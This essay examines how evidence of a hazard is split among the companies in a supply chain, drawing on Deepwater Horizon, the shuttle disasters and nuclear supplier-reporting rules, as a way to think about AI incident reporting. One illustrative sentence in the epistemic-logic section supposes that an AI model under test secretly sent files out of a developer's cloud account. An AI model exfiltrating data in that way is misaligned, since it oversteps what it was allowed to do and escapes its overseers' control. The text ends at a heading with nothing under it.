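# How knowledge of AI incidents is split among developers, contractors, partners and cloud providers

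## What it means for knowledge of a danger to be split

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and began a spill of nearly five million barrels of crude oil. Three companies had worked on the well. BP, the "operator", led the project and answered for it to the regulator. Transocean owned and ran the rig. Halliburton pumped the cement that should have sealed the bottom of the well. Each had a partial view of the well's condition, and the national commission that investigated the spill traced it to mistakes by all three, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson recounts in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014).

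AI systems also come out of partnerships between companies, so the same division of evidence could arise before an AI accident. For example, a chatbot might answer patients' questions for a chain of clinics. The developer trained the underlying model. A cloud host rents out the computers on which the model trains and runs. A data vendor supplied some of the training material by paying nurses to write and grade sample answers. Before release, an external evaluator, which may be a company, a non-profit or a government institute, spent two weeks trying to make the model give dangerous advice. The chain of clinics is an API customer, meaning that its app sends patients' questions to the model and receives the replies through an application programming interface, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. An investor put money into the developer in return for a share of the company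 and regular news about the business.

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a similar real-world arrangement, in which a hospital uses an X-ray tool from one company, which buys its voice recognition from another. Brown worries that the firm that finds a fault may lack the access or skill to fix it, and so needs a way to send the problem back up the chain to the supplier that can.

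Now suppose the chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, and a nurse notices before the patient swallows anything. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The transcript of the conversation is an incident signal, meaning evidence that a dangerous event has happened, is happening or nearly happened. If a reporting duty applies, the clinics must by law tell a public authority, while a notification clause in their contract with the developer would require them to tell the developer. The European Union's AI Act uses "serious incident" for an event whose harm is grave enough to require a report, and California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, uses "critical safety incident" for the events that those developers must report to the state.

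One bad transcript proves little. But perhaps the evaluator saw the same error once during testing and put it down to chance, and perhaps the vendor's nurses had complained that some of the dosing examples were missing their decimal points. Each observation seems minor on its own, but together they point to a fault that could kill someone. Knowledge of a danger is split when several organisations together hold enough evidence to recognise it, but no single one does.

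A simpler explanation for most accidents that look like this is that the lead company had enough evidence by itself and failed to act on it. If the company already knew of the danger, a law that makes everyone else send it more information will not do much good.

### Three ways a warning fails

A warning can fail because nobody sees it, because those who see it do not understand it, or because those who understand it do not pass it on. The two American space shuttle disasters include an example of each.

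The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing at launch and made a hole in it. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) explains that cameras had filmed the strike but not the damaged area, so nobody saw the hole. Staff asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The mission's managers refused each time, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels and partly because the managers did not believe that foam could be a critical threat. Pooling everything that everyone knew would still not have revealed the hole, but it would have given them better reasons to look for damage.

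The space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, shows the other two. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) used more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors to reconstruct nearly ten years of decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers saw damage to the boosters after a number of flights, but for years they did not grasp the warning. Each time, they found a local cause, fixed it and calculated that the remaining risk was acceptable. The next flights often came back without damage, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

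On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference. The contractor's engineers in Utah advised against flying because the forecast was for unprecedented cold. Their managers left the line to confer, overruled them, and came back recommending a launch. Nobody at the other two sites learned that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at those sites were expecting a cancellation.

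Choo sorts such failures into three kinds too, though he draws the lines in other places. One of his cases belongs to none of the three above. In mid-1994 an internal audit at Barings Bank criticised the bank for letting one trader, Nick Leeson, run both the trading desk in Singapore and the back office there. At least four senior executives saw the audit. By February 1995, when about a billion dollars of unauthorised losses bankrupted the bank, they had still not separated the two jobs. The warning had reached the people who could act on it, in writing, months ahead. (Whether they failed to grasp it or grasped it and did nothing is hard to tell from outside, and this will be a recurring nuisance in accident cases.)

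When knowledge of a danger is split, each party usually sees one piece of the evidence without recognizing the danger, because no piece is alarming until it is combined with the others. If the pieces are never combined because someone who had a good idea of what they meant kept quiet, the problem is also partly a failure to pass on information.

### Turner, Vaughan and Thompson

The British sociologist Barry Turner was early in treating accidents as failures of information. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three disasters, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. By Choo's count, Turner analysed 84 British government inquiry reports. He found what he called an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate while people overlook or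 misread them.

The oil well closely fits one of Turner's conditions for this, in which several parties handle a vague problem, cannot all get the same information about it, and so interpret it differently. He called this a "variable disjunction of information", a phrase his widow Janet Howd quotes in *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (2018). Turner also saw that the parties are seldom equals. In passages from his book collected in *Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023), he lists disregard of outsiders' complaints among the causes of disaster and observes that powerful organisations get to specify which hazards they recognise. A subcontractor may therefore have good evidence of something that the lead company does not recognise as a hazard.

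The American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out a weakness in this kind of evidence, in a remark that Bills and colleagues also quote. Investigators examine only the systems that failed. Nobody holds an inquiry into a well that gave off scattered warning signs and then produced oil for twenty years without an accident. Turner's reports can therefore show that scattered signals are common before disasters, but not how often the same pattern occurs when no disaster follows.

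Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why signals stay scattered even when nobody is hiding anything. Work in one part of a large organisation is mostly invisible from the other parts, specialists write in language that outsiders cannot follow, and the people at the top depend on summaries that leave things out. Vaughan applies the idea both within and between organisations. NASA had built a review system to counter the problem, circulating risk assessments in advance and paying outsiders to challenge them. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers had so much paperwork that they fell back on oral briefings from the engineers whose work they were reviewing. This suggests that making everybody report everything may not cure split knowledge.

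The same study describes engineers who had the data to show a danger but had not put it together. After the accident, several of them said they had lacked the figures to convince NASA. Two investigators for the presidential commission, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches, which no one on the call had done, and found a plain correlation between damage and cold.

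Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, since the managers had followed NASA's rules. The presidential commission had judged the managers more harshly. Vaughan's later chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) reports the commission's finding that the contractor reversed its advice at NASA's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". On that reading, the warning reached NASA, but the contractor withdrew it to protect a commercial relationship. The chapter also describes people at the edges of the decision who had relevant information but did not feel entitled to speak. I think both problems are plausible in any industry where a contractor has to bring bad news to the company that pays it.

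Thompson's "problem of many hands" concerns blame more than knowledge. His 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* introduced it as the problem that when many people contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Knowledge matters here because ignorance is an excuse, and ignorance is common in large organisations, where the people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson accepts the excuse only up to a point. He argues that some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions without waiting for proof. On Deepwater Horizon, he leans towards the simpler explanation that many individuals had both the authority and the knowledge to change the practices that led to the errors, though he does not break that knowledge down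 by company.

### What a group would know if it pooled its facts

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has an exact version of this idea. A group has "distributed knowledge" of a fact if its members could work it out by combining everything they know. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, describe it as what someone would know if they could tell two possible worlds apart whenever any member of the group could. The field's standard textbook is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues.

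Suppose files leave a developer's cloud account at three in the morning. Either an employee copied them, a scheduled backup ran, an outsider broke in, or an AI model under test sent them out. The cloud host's login records rule out the outsider but not the other three. The developer knows that no employee was working and no backup was due, but cannot rule out a break-in. Neither knows that the model did it, but if they combined what they know, only the model would remain. If $S_i$ is the set of possibilities that party $i$ cannot rule out, the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every possibility in $\bigcap_i S_i$.

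Knowledge of a danger is split among a group only if its members could identify the danger together but none could identify it alone. Logicians' term "distributed knowledge" is broader, because it also covers anything a single member knows, including cases in which the lead company already knew everything.

People can seldom use warnings to rule out possibilities this cleanly. A warning is usually only partial evidence that the danger is real, so they have to judge how likely it is, and they may stop work only if someone's estimate gets high enough.

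### A worked example

Suppose that one project in a hundred is dangerous. Three companies work on each project, and each may come across its own sign of trouble, which turns up in half of the dangerous projects and a tenth of the safe ones. The sign is thus five times likelier if the danger is real. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of danger by five for every such sign, provided that the signs are independent (meaning that, among dangerous projects and among safe ones, one company's sign makes another's no more likely). The odds start at 1 to 99, so after $k$ signs

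$$P(\text{danger}) = \frac{5^k}{5^k + 99}.$$

| Signs pooled | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | about 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | about 56% |

Suppose each company would stop work at a 25% chance of danger. A company that knows only its own sign puts the chance at 5% and reasonably carries on. Two companies that compare notes put it at 20% and also carry on. If they ask the third company and it has looked and found nothing, the figure drops to 12%. The chance reaches the 25% threshold only when all three signs are combined.

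If each company stopped work at a 5% chance of danger, most of its stops would be unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 projects are dangerous. A given company will find its sign in 500 of the dangerous projects and 9,900 of the safe ones, so it would stop about twenty safe projects for every dangerous one. If the companies pool what they know, they can stop only when all three signs appear together, which happens in 125 dangerous projects and 99 safe ones. That is a much more reliable warning, but it still misses seven in eight dangerous projects.

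The example also assumes that the three companies hold equally good evidence, which someone who blames the lead company would dispute. If one company held a sign that was fifty times as likely when the danger is real, instead of five times, its own estimate would be 34%, and it should stop work without hearing from anyone else.

The most harmful assumption, though, is that the three signs are independent. If all three companies are worried because they read the same pressure gauge, or because the same faulty log feeds all their dashboards, they have only one sign between them, and the chance of danger is 5% however many of them report it. Even occasional sharing has a large effect. Suppose that in just 5% of projects the three signs depend on a single source, so that they appear together or not at all, each as often as before. All three then appear in about 144 of the dangerous projects and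 about 589 of the safe ones. The chance of danger, given all three signs, falls from 56% to just under 20%, which is too low to set off the alarm.

Three independent sources almost never give false warnings at the same time, but one mistaken source can lead to three false warnings. Companies that pool their warnings therefore also need to pass on where each one came from. A cloud host that alerts a developer because its own network records look odd gives the developer new evidence. If the host sends the alert because of a complaint from a customer who has already complained to the developer, the alert adds no evidence, and a developer who counts both will overestimate the danger.

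## What BP, Transocean and Halliburton each knew before the 2010 blowout

The Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well when it exploded. The companies working on the well were in a more complicated position than the three in that example. Some of their evidence was far stronger than the rest, people from different companies often read the same gauge, and BP was paying the others. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives the fullest account of which company had what evidence. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, and his team compiled it from company documents, interviews and new laboratory tests. They could not compel testimony, and Halliburton declined several of their requests for witnesses.

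### Who did what on the well

BP had bought the right to drill at the site, and its engineers in Houston designed the well, but contractors did nearly all the physical work. Of the 126 people on the rig on 20 April, 79 worked for Transocean and only seven for BP. BP's most senior people aboard were two "well site leaders", who each worked a 12-hour shift. The operation cost BP about $1 million a day. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, and its lead engineer on the project, Jesse Gagliano, had an office in BP's building, on the same floor as the company's Macondo engineers. Sperry Drilling, a Halliburton subsidiary, supplied technicians who watched the well's instruments. Two investors, Anadarko and MOEX, owned 25% and 10% of the well and paid part of the costs in return for a share of any profits.

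Oil and gas deep under the seabed are at very high pressure. During drilling, the crew keeps them out of the hole with drilling mud, a dense fluid whose weight counters that pressure. When the hole is deep enough, the crew lowers a steel pipe into it and pumps cement down the pipe, out of the bottom and up into the gap between the steel and the rock. Once the cement sets, it should seal off the oil and gas.

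The Deepwater Horizon was then due to leave, and a cheaper rig would come later to start production. Before leaving, the crew had to swap much of the mud for seawater. The mud weighed about 14 pounds per gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, and BP's plan called for a column of seawater 8,367 feet tall. The pressure at the bottom of the well would therefore fall by about

$$0.052 \times (14 - 8.6) \times 8{,}367 \approx 2{,}350$$

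pounds per square inch (psi), where 0.052 converts gallons and feet into psi. After that the cement would have to hold back the oil and gas.

A negative pressure test shows whether the cement can keep oil and gas out of the well without the weight of the mud, while there is still time to put the mud back. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, seals the well off from the weight of the mud above, releases pressure until the gauge reads zero, and closes the valve. The gauge then stays at zero if the cement is sound and rises if fluid is leaking in. The well passed two other kinds of pressure test that day, but neither could check the cement at the bottom.

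### Halliburton's cement tests and its gas-flow model

BP and Halliburton had chosen foamed cement, which contains nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, partly because heavier cement might have cracked the fragile rock around the well. The bubbles have to stay small and evenly spread until the cement sets. If they merge or escape, oil and gas may be able to seep through. A laboratory can check for this by letting a sample harden and weighing the top and bottom. Halliburton wanted a density of 14.5 pounds per gallon throughout. A denser sample has lost gas or never held enough, and a difference between top and bottom suggests that the bubbles have moved.

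Halliburton's laboratory in Louisiana ran the test four times in 2010. Before three of the tests, staff "conditioned" the cement, a step meant to imitate its trip down the well.

| Approximate date | Top (pounds per gallon) | Bottom (pounds per gallon) | Hours of conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2 |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 1.5 |
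| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 3 |

The Chief Counsel's team counted the first three tests as clear failures and the last as borderline at best, because industry experts thought that three hours of conditioning had biased it towards a pass. Halliburton's lawyers maintained that the laboratory finished the last test on the afternoon of 19 April, a few hours before pumping began. They offered no evidence that anyone looked at the result before the job.

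Halliburton disputed most of this. It argued that the February recipe contained about twice as much retarder (a chemical that slows setting) as the final one, and that its staff had run the 13 April test incorrectly. In a statement carried by the shipping news site gCaptain, it accused the commission of selectively omitting information that Halliburton had supplied. But it admitted that it had not tested the final mixture for stability, according to ENR's *Halliburton Rebuts Contention It Botched Gulf Mud Mix*. (The *Chief Counsel's Report* gives the retarder in the last test as both 0.08 and 0.09 gallons per sack. The mixture pumped into the well had 0.09.) Cement specialists at the oil company Chevron later ran nine tests for the commission on the same kinds of ingredients, and could not make a stable foam in any of them.

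Before the blowout, BP received the results of one of the three failed foam tests. Halliburton's Gagliano attached the 17 February test to an 8 March email about his cementing plans, and sent it again on 1 April. The lab report had no summary or pass mark, and it gave weights as specific gravity. To spot the failure, a BP engineer would have had to know the target weight, convert it to a specific gravity of about 1.74, and compare that with the sample's figure of about 1.91. On 17 April Gagliano sent two more lab reports on a recipe close to the final one, but they left out the foam test that had failed a few days before.

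BP's engineers had reason to question Halliburton's work, though. On 8 March, the day the first result arrived, one of BP's own cementing experts warned the Macondo team that traces of oil-based mud could make the foam break down. The team had asked Halliburton to replace Gagliano because it thought he was late with tests. And in 2007 a consultant hired by BP to review Halliburton's work on another project had complained that its laboratory reports were hard to evaluate and often incomplete. Even so, BP went ahead without asking to see the final foam tests. "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests," a BP representative told the investigators. In a letter to the commissioners, Bartlit blamed both companies and stressed that each had results in March predicting that the foam would be unstable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon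 explosion showed faulty cement, panel says* (2010).

Halliburton's other warning, about centralizers, reached BP more directly. Centralizers hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole. Where the pipe leans against the rock, cement flows round the wide side and leaves mud on the narrow side, forming a channel that gas can flow through. BP had six centralizers on hand. On 15 April Gagliano put new measurements of the hole into a computer model, which showed that six would leave channels and 21 would leave far fewer. He told BP's engineers that afternoon, and they had 15 more on a helicopter by the next morning.

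John Guide, the BP manager in Houston who supervised operations on the rig, then cancelled the extra centralizers. He feared that the separate collars holding them in place might slip and jam the pipe on its way down. Fitting the centralizers would also take ten hours. BP did not tell the supplier, whose technician had flown out to oversee the work and learned of the decision only by asking. When the technician called his supervisor, he was told, "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

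Gagliano heard the news from a Halliburton colleague on the rig. He asked BP to confirm it, got no reply, and ran the model again on 18 April. It now predicted a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. He attached the output to an email at nine that evening, when the crew was already lowering the pipe. The next morning he raised the issue of the mud channels with Gregg Walz, who led BP's engineering team. Walz raised it with Guide, but BP pumped the cement with six centralizers.

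Engineers at both companies therefore had the same prediction, but neither connected it with a blowout. BP's engineers thought the worst outcome would be repairing the cement later. Gagliano told congressional investigators that he had not expected a well-control problem. The model was also flawed because Gagliano had assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong pressure in the oil-bearing rock. The Chief Counsel's team rejected both Halliburton's claim that the shortage of centralizers caused the cement to fail and BP's claim that it probably made no difference. Transocean, whose crew would rely on the cement, never learned that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers.

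### Transocean's near miss in the North Sea

Transocean had its own warning four months before the blowout, when one of its crews came close to the same accident. On 23 December 2009, its rig Sedco 711 was working for Shell on the Bardolino field in the British North Sea. The crew was pumping seawater through the well, which left the pressure inside lower than the pressure of the oil and gas outside. A valve holding back the oil and gas then failed, according to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*.

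Fox News (2015), citing internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* had reviewed, reported that dark liquid shot out of the well and gas began to surround the rig while workers scrambled for the lifeboats. The crew regained control before the gas caught fire. Nobody was hurt, and three barrels of drilling fluid went overboard. As at Macondo, the crew had removed heavy fluid, relied on a barrier that then failed, and not noticed the pressure in time. Process Engineering's *Silent killer on Deepwater Horizon* quotes the commission as calling the two events "eerily similar".

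Transocean's executives responded by holding conference calls with managers and, according to an account published by gCaptain, ordering changes to the company's well safety policies. On 5 April 2010, fifteen days before the blowout, the company told crews in a ten-page advisory to "remain focused on well control".

Accounts differ on how much of this reached the Deepwater Horizon. Fox News reported that the crew did get the warning, while the gCaptain item left it unclear whether the policy changes had arrived. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that Transocean had not informed the crew of the crucial lessons. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a crew can receive a memo about staying alert without learning what fooled the last crew.

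The lesson from Sedco 711 was probably hard to transfer to the Gulf of Mexico for several reasons. The rig was preparing a well for production instead of drilling one, it had a different customer and regulator, and a valve had failed, not cement. A manager in the Gulf could easily have put the North Sea incident down to a local cause and moved on, as the shuttle engineers Vaughan studied did with each damaged booster. Transocean also had no obvious training or written guidance to add the lesson to. It did not train its staff to run or interpret negative pressure tests, which regulators did not then require, and its well control handbook did not describe one. Crews learned the test through general work experience, mostly on their own rigs.

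Most of this was a failure within one company. A clause obliging Transocean to tell BP about hazards on the Macondo well might not have covered a near miss involving a valve in Scottish waters. A duty to tell every customer about serious near misses anywhere would have covered it, and would have given BP's engineers a reason to ask what the crew knew about such tests.

### BP's late changes and the test of 20 April

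BP's engineers wrote at least four versions of the procedure for closing up the well in the nine days before the crew began. On 12 April one of the well site leaders complained by email that the rig was "in the dark" about the procedure. The first draft placed the last cement plug 933 feet below the seabed, while the final version placed it 3,300 feet below the seabed and required the crew to replace all the mud above that depth with seawater before setting the plug.

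Each change had a reason. BP wanted this rig, rather than a later one, to fit a device that locks the pipe in place, because that would save about five and a half days and more than $2 million. The engineers wanted to fit it last so that nothing would damage it, and the fitting method needed about 3,000 feet of clear space underneath. BP therefore planned to set the plug deeper, which meant removing more mud from the well. As a result, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the well while the crew replaced the mud. The backup was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed, which would help only if somebody noticed trouble in time. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risk of these changes. Guide complained to his manager that week that the well site leaders felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants".

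A team from the oil services company Schlumberger was waiting on the rig with instruments that can measure the cement behind a steel pipe. BP had decided to use them only if fluid leaked into the rock during pumping. None seemed to, so BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April, which saved about eight hours of rig time. The service would have cost about $128,000. A full return of fluid shows that the rock did not crack, but it doesn't show where the cement went or whether mud mixed with it. The Chief Counsel's team acknowledged that most oil companies would also have skipped the measurement at that stage, but thought BP should have made it because the job was so risky. Gagliano later said that he "was never asked" but would have recommended the measurement.

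The crew had seen another odd reading on 19 April, before the cement went in. Valves near the bottom of the pipe were meant to let cement out but not back in, and closing them required a mud flow of about six barrels a minute, according to the manufacturer. At first nothing flowed. The crew raised the pressure nine times, until something suddenly gave way at 3,142 psi, but the flow never rose above 4.3 barrels a minute. BP's people on the rig did consult their engineers ashore, and the team assumed the valves had closed.

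The negative pressure test began at about 5 p.m. on 20 April. The crew let the pressure out of the drill pipe three times, and each time it came back, reaching 1,400 psi on the third. Later analysis showed that the gauge would have read about the same with no cement in the well.

The men on the rig then repeated the test on a second pipe, the kill line, and saw no flow or pressure for half an hour. But the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi, and the two pipes should have shown the same pressure because they ran into the same well. Something may have clogged the kill line. To keep the mud and seawater apart, BP had used 454 barrels of thick material left over from plugging leaks, because using it in the well would let the company dump it at sea under a legal exemption instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste.

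According to BP's witnesses, a Transocean supervisor, Jason Anderson, attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud presses on a rubber seal and transmits pressure to the well below. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean has challenged the witnesses' account. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted agreed that no such effect exists. Both of BP's well site leaders accepted the explanation, although one, Donald Vidrine, kept talking about the reading for so long that the crew found it funny.

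Apparently nobody on the rig called the engineers ashore to ask about the test, and neither company had a rule requiring it. Shortly before nine, Mark Hafle, a BP engineer, called from Houston to see how things were going. Vidrine told him that there had been trouble with the test but that the crew had resolved it. Hafle had the well's data on his screen while they talked, about an hour before the first explosion at 9:49.

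### The investors who could see the data

Hafle was looking at instrument readings that Sperry sent ashore in real time. Anadarko and MOEX, which had invested in the well, had access to the same feed, but Transocean, which owned the rig, had no access from its offices.

Pressure readings in the feed looked wrong from 9:01 p.m., 48 minutes before the explosion. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that nobody who received the data ashore was checking it for signs of a blowout. BP and the two investors seem to have used it to study the geology. They also saw less than the crew could, because the feed left out the rig's own meter that could detect fluid going overboard and a video camera pointed at the pipe through which fluid returned.

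In the Chief Counsel's breakdown of roles, Transocean's drillers and Sperry's technician were responsible for watching the live data, and BP's well site leaders and Transocean's managers were accountable for operations. The investors, Anadarko and MOEX, appear only as companies that could view the data. The federal government still sued both over the spill, along with BP and Transocean, seeking civil penalties and a declaration of liability for oil pollution. The judge did not list the two investors among the defendants for the 2013 trial on fault, and he later assigned them no share of it. That trial concerned the companies that did the work and made the equipment, so its outcome is not a finding that an investor with access to live data may ignore it.

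### The warnings side by side

| Signal | Who held it | Date | Who else heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss on Sedco 711 | Transocean | 23 December 2009 | Accounts conflict on the Deepwater Horizon crew |
| Foam test, failed | Halliburton | 13 February 2010 | Nobody at BP before the blowout |
| Foam test, failed | Halliburton | 17 February | BP, as an email attachment on 8 March and 1 April |
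| Advice that oil-based mud could break down the foam | BP's cementing expert | 8 March | BP's Macondo engineers |
| Foam test, failed | Halliburton | 13 April | Nobody at BP |
| Model showing six centralizers to be too few | Halliburton | 15 April | BP the same day; Transocean never |
| Model showing "severe" gas flow | Halliburton | 18 April | BP that evening, as an email attachment |
| Foam test, borderline | Halliburton | 18 April | BP on 26 April, after the blowout |
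| Trouble closing the valves at the bottom of the pipe | BP and Transocean staff on the rig | 19 April | BP's engineers ashore; Halliburton |
| 1,400 psi in the negative pressure test | BP and Transocean staff on the rig | 20 April, about 6 p.m. | A BP engineer ashore, who heard that the crew had resolved the trouble |
| Odd pressures in the live data | Transocean and Sperry staff on the rig | 20 April, from 9:01 p.m. | BP, Anadarko and MOEX could see part of the data |

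### Whether BP already knew enough

The table partly supports the idea that knowledge was split. Halliburton withheld two failed tests from BP, and BP received a third failing result in a form that was easy to overlook. The Chief Counsel's team faulted BP, Transocean and Halliburton for not passing important information to people who might have changed the outcome.

This interpretation is strongest for the men who had to explain the 1,400 psi reading. They seem to have assumed that the cement was good, and kept testing and explaining until the results fitted. Someone who knew about the failed foam tests, the prediction of severe gas flow and the escape on Sedco 711 would have thought a bad seal much more likely from the start, and would have been less willing to accept the bladder effect as an explanation. Process Engineering reported from the commission's findings that many people at BP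 and Halliburton knew the cement job was difficult and did not tell the crew monitoring the well.

But much of the gap was inside BP, between Houston and the rig, so a contract between companies would not have addressed it. Bob Kaluza, a BP well site leader on his first stint in that job on the Deepwater Horizon, also lacked this information. The Chief Counsel's team listed twelve risks to the cement, from the small amount pumped to the failure to measure the result, and doubted that any one person at BP had identified them all.

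The courts gave the rival explanation a good deal of weight. In September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier found BP 67% responsible, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3% (AFP, 2014). He ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and knew Macondo was particularly dangerous because of the high risk of a blowout. That November, he refused BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

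Barbier also disagreed with the investigators about what had gone wrong underground. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), he found that the cement was unstable but that this did not cause the blowout. He concluded that the valves never closed on 19 April, and that the attempt to close them broke open the bottom section of the pipe, letting the cement flow out through the break into the wrong place. The Chief Counsel's team had considered it a remote possibility that a break in the pipe affected the cement's position.

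Halliburton's unreported tests are the plainest example at Macondo of one company holding evidence that another needed, but it is disputed whether they mattered to the outcome. If Barbier is right, they did not, and the event that did matter was one that BP's staff had watched on the rig and discussed with engineers ashore. If the Chief Counsel's team is right that unstable foam may have contributed, a frank email from Halliburton in February or April could have led to a new cement recipe.

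The two inquiries agree on the importance of the negative pressure test. *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part III*, a summary of the case by the law firm Morrow & Sheppard, lists it as the "single act" for which the judge found BP grossly negligent. The 1,400 psi reading resembles the strong sign at the end of the earlier worked example, which should have stopped work without help from other companies. BP and Transocean staff had the same gauges in front of them, and BP's well site leaders had the final say.

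However, BP's legal fault is a poor measure of what it knew. Barbier held BP responsible for its employees' gross negligence whether or not the company had authorised or later approved their actions, as JD Supra explains. BP could therefore be grossly negligent because of what happened on the rig, even if nobody in Houston understood the reading. The well site leaders themselves seem to have misread it, rather than understood it and carried on regardless. Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect to BP's management after the blowout. It seems fair to say that BP had the evidence and misread it, but "BP knew" is too strong.

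Each company's account placed the decisive failure elsewhere. BP's internal investigation criticised Halliburton's cement, though it conceded that a formal risk assessment might have led the team to measure the result of the cement job. Halliburton maintained that judging the cement was the operator's job. Transocean argued that its crew were tradesmen, not engineers, and could not have been expected to interpret the test. The Chief Counsel's team found this hard to accept because Transocean relied on the same crew to recognise the same signs when oil and gas entered a well during drilling.

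The explanation that BP held enough evidence fits the facts better, at least for the last day. BP received a failed foam test, a prediction of severe gas flow and a failed pressure test, and went ahead after each. It would probably also have gone ahead after two more failing results in the same unreadable format. A blunt statement from Halliburton that the cement was not ready might have had more effect, as might a call to shore while the gauge read 1,400 psi. Guide said afterwards that he would have expected such a call. The commission thought that the blowout might not have happened if the well site leaders had told BP's engineers about the readings.

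## Earlier laws that made suppliers report hazards

Halliburton had results from failed cement tests that its customer never saw. One remedy is to require suppliers to report hazards directly to a public authority, without waiting for the customer to ask. American regulators have tried versions of this in nuclear power, the car industry and, after the Macondo blowout, offshore drilling.

### The nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21

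In 1974 Congress put a reporting duty into the Energy Reorganization Act to help "anticipate problems before the event" at nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, implemented the duty in a rule, 10 CFR Part 21, published in the Federal Register (1977). The rule binds the directors and senior officers of companies that build, own or run a nuclear plant, or that supply it with safety-related parts or services. An officer who obtains information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must notify the NRC. In 1977 the officer had two days to do so, and five to put it in writing. Officers were exempt only if they actually knew that the NRC had already been informed.

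The NRC read "supplier" broadly, to include firms that only design, inspect, test or advise, since a faulty design can be as dangerous as a faulty part. For power reactors, the duty also applies to suppliers many contracts away from the plant's owner. If a supplier finds a departure from the buyer's specification and has not corrected it, the supplier must either work out whether the departure is dangerous or tell the buyer, who may know better what the part is for.

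The penalties were small and fell on individuals. A director who "knowingly and consciously" failed to report faced a fine of up to $5,000 a day, capped at $25,000 in any 30 days. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted to bar companies from reimbursing their directors for these fines. The majority left that to state law and expected bad publicity to provide much of the deterrence.

The duty to report took effect on 6 July 1977. Companies had until 6 January 1978 to set up internal procedures for passing engineers' concerns to an officer. The event that would test the rule happened between those dates.

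### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Water under high pressure cools the core of a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. If a valve sticks open and the water escapes, emergency pumps force more in. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought there was plenty of water and shut off the emergency supply. The plant was running at about 10% of full power and was not damaged. A month later, during another disturbance, the operators bypassed the emergency supply again.

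J. J. Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote a memo on 1 November about the guidance that customers needed on the emergency pumps. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, gave a starker warning in a memo on 9 February 1978. He thought that if this had happened at full power, with fuel that had been in use for some time, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel possibly damaged. An NRC inspection report of September 1979 quotes Dunn's memo.

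Dunn sent the memo to James Taylor, the company's licensing manager, who had the final say on what Babcock & Wilcox reported under Part 21. Taylor's sworn account is in the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. He agreed that the memo raised a safety concern, but he thought it had come to the wrong office, because his section did not write operating instructions. He suggested that a subordinate speak to the service department. A week later Dunn wrote again to say that he and the service department had agreed on the content of new instructions. Taylor assumed that the matter was being dealt with and never checked. As far as he knew, nobody told any of the company's customers.

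On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again cut back the emergency water. This reactor had been running near full power, and about half of its core melted. That summer NRC staff received questions about two newspaper articles. According to NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, the articles indicated that the company's analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious if operators had received them in time.

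Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse, had reported one of the events to the NRC in November 1977. Knowledge of the event was not split in the strict sense, because the owner, the reactor maker and the regulator all knew that something had happened. Dunn had also worked out what the event would mean at full power, but his conclusion did not reach the people at other companies who needed it.

### Why the duty did not produce a report

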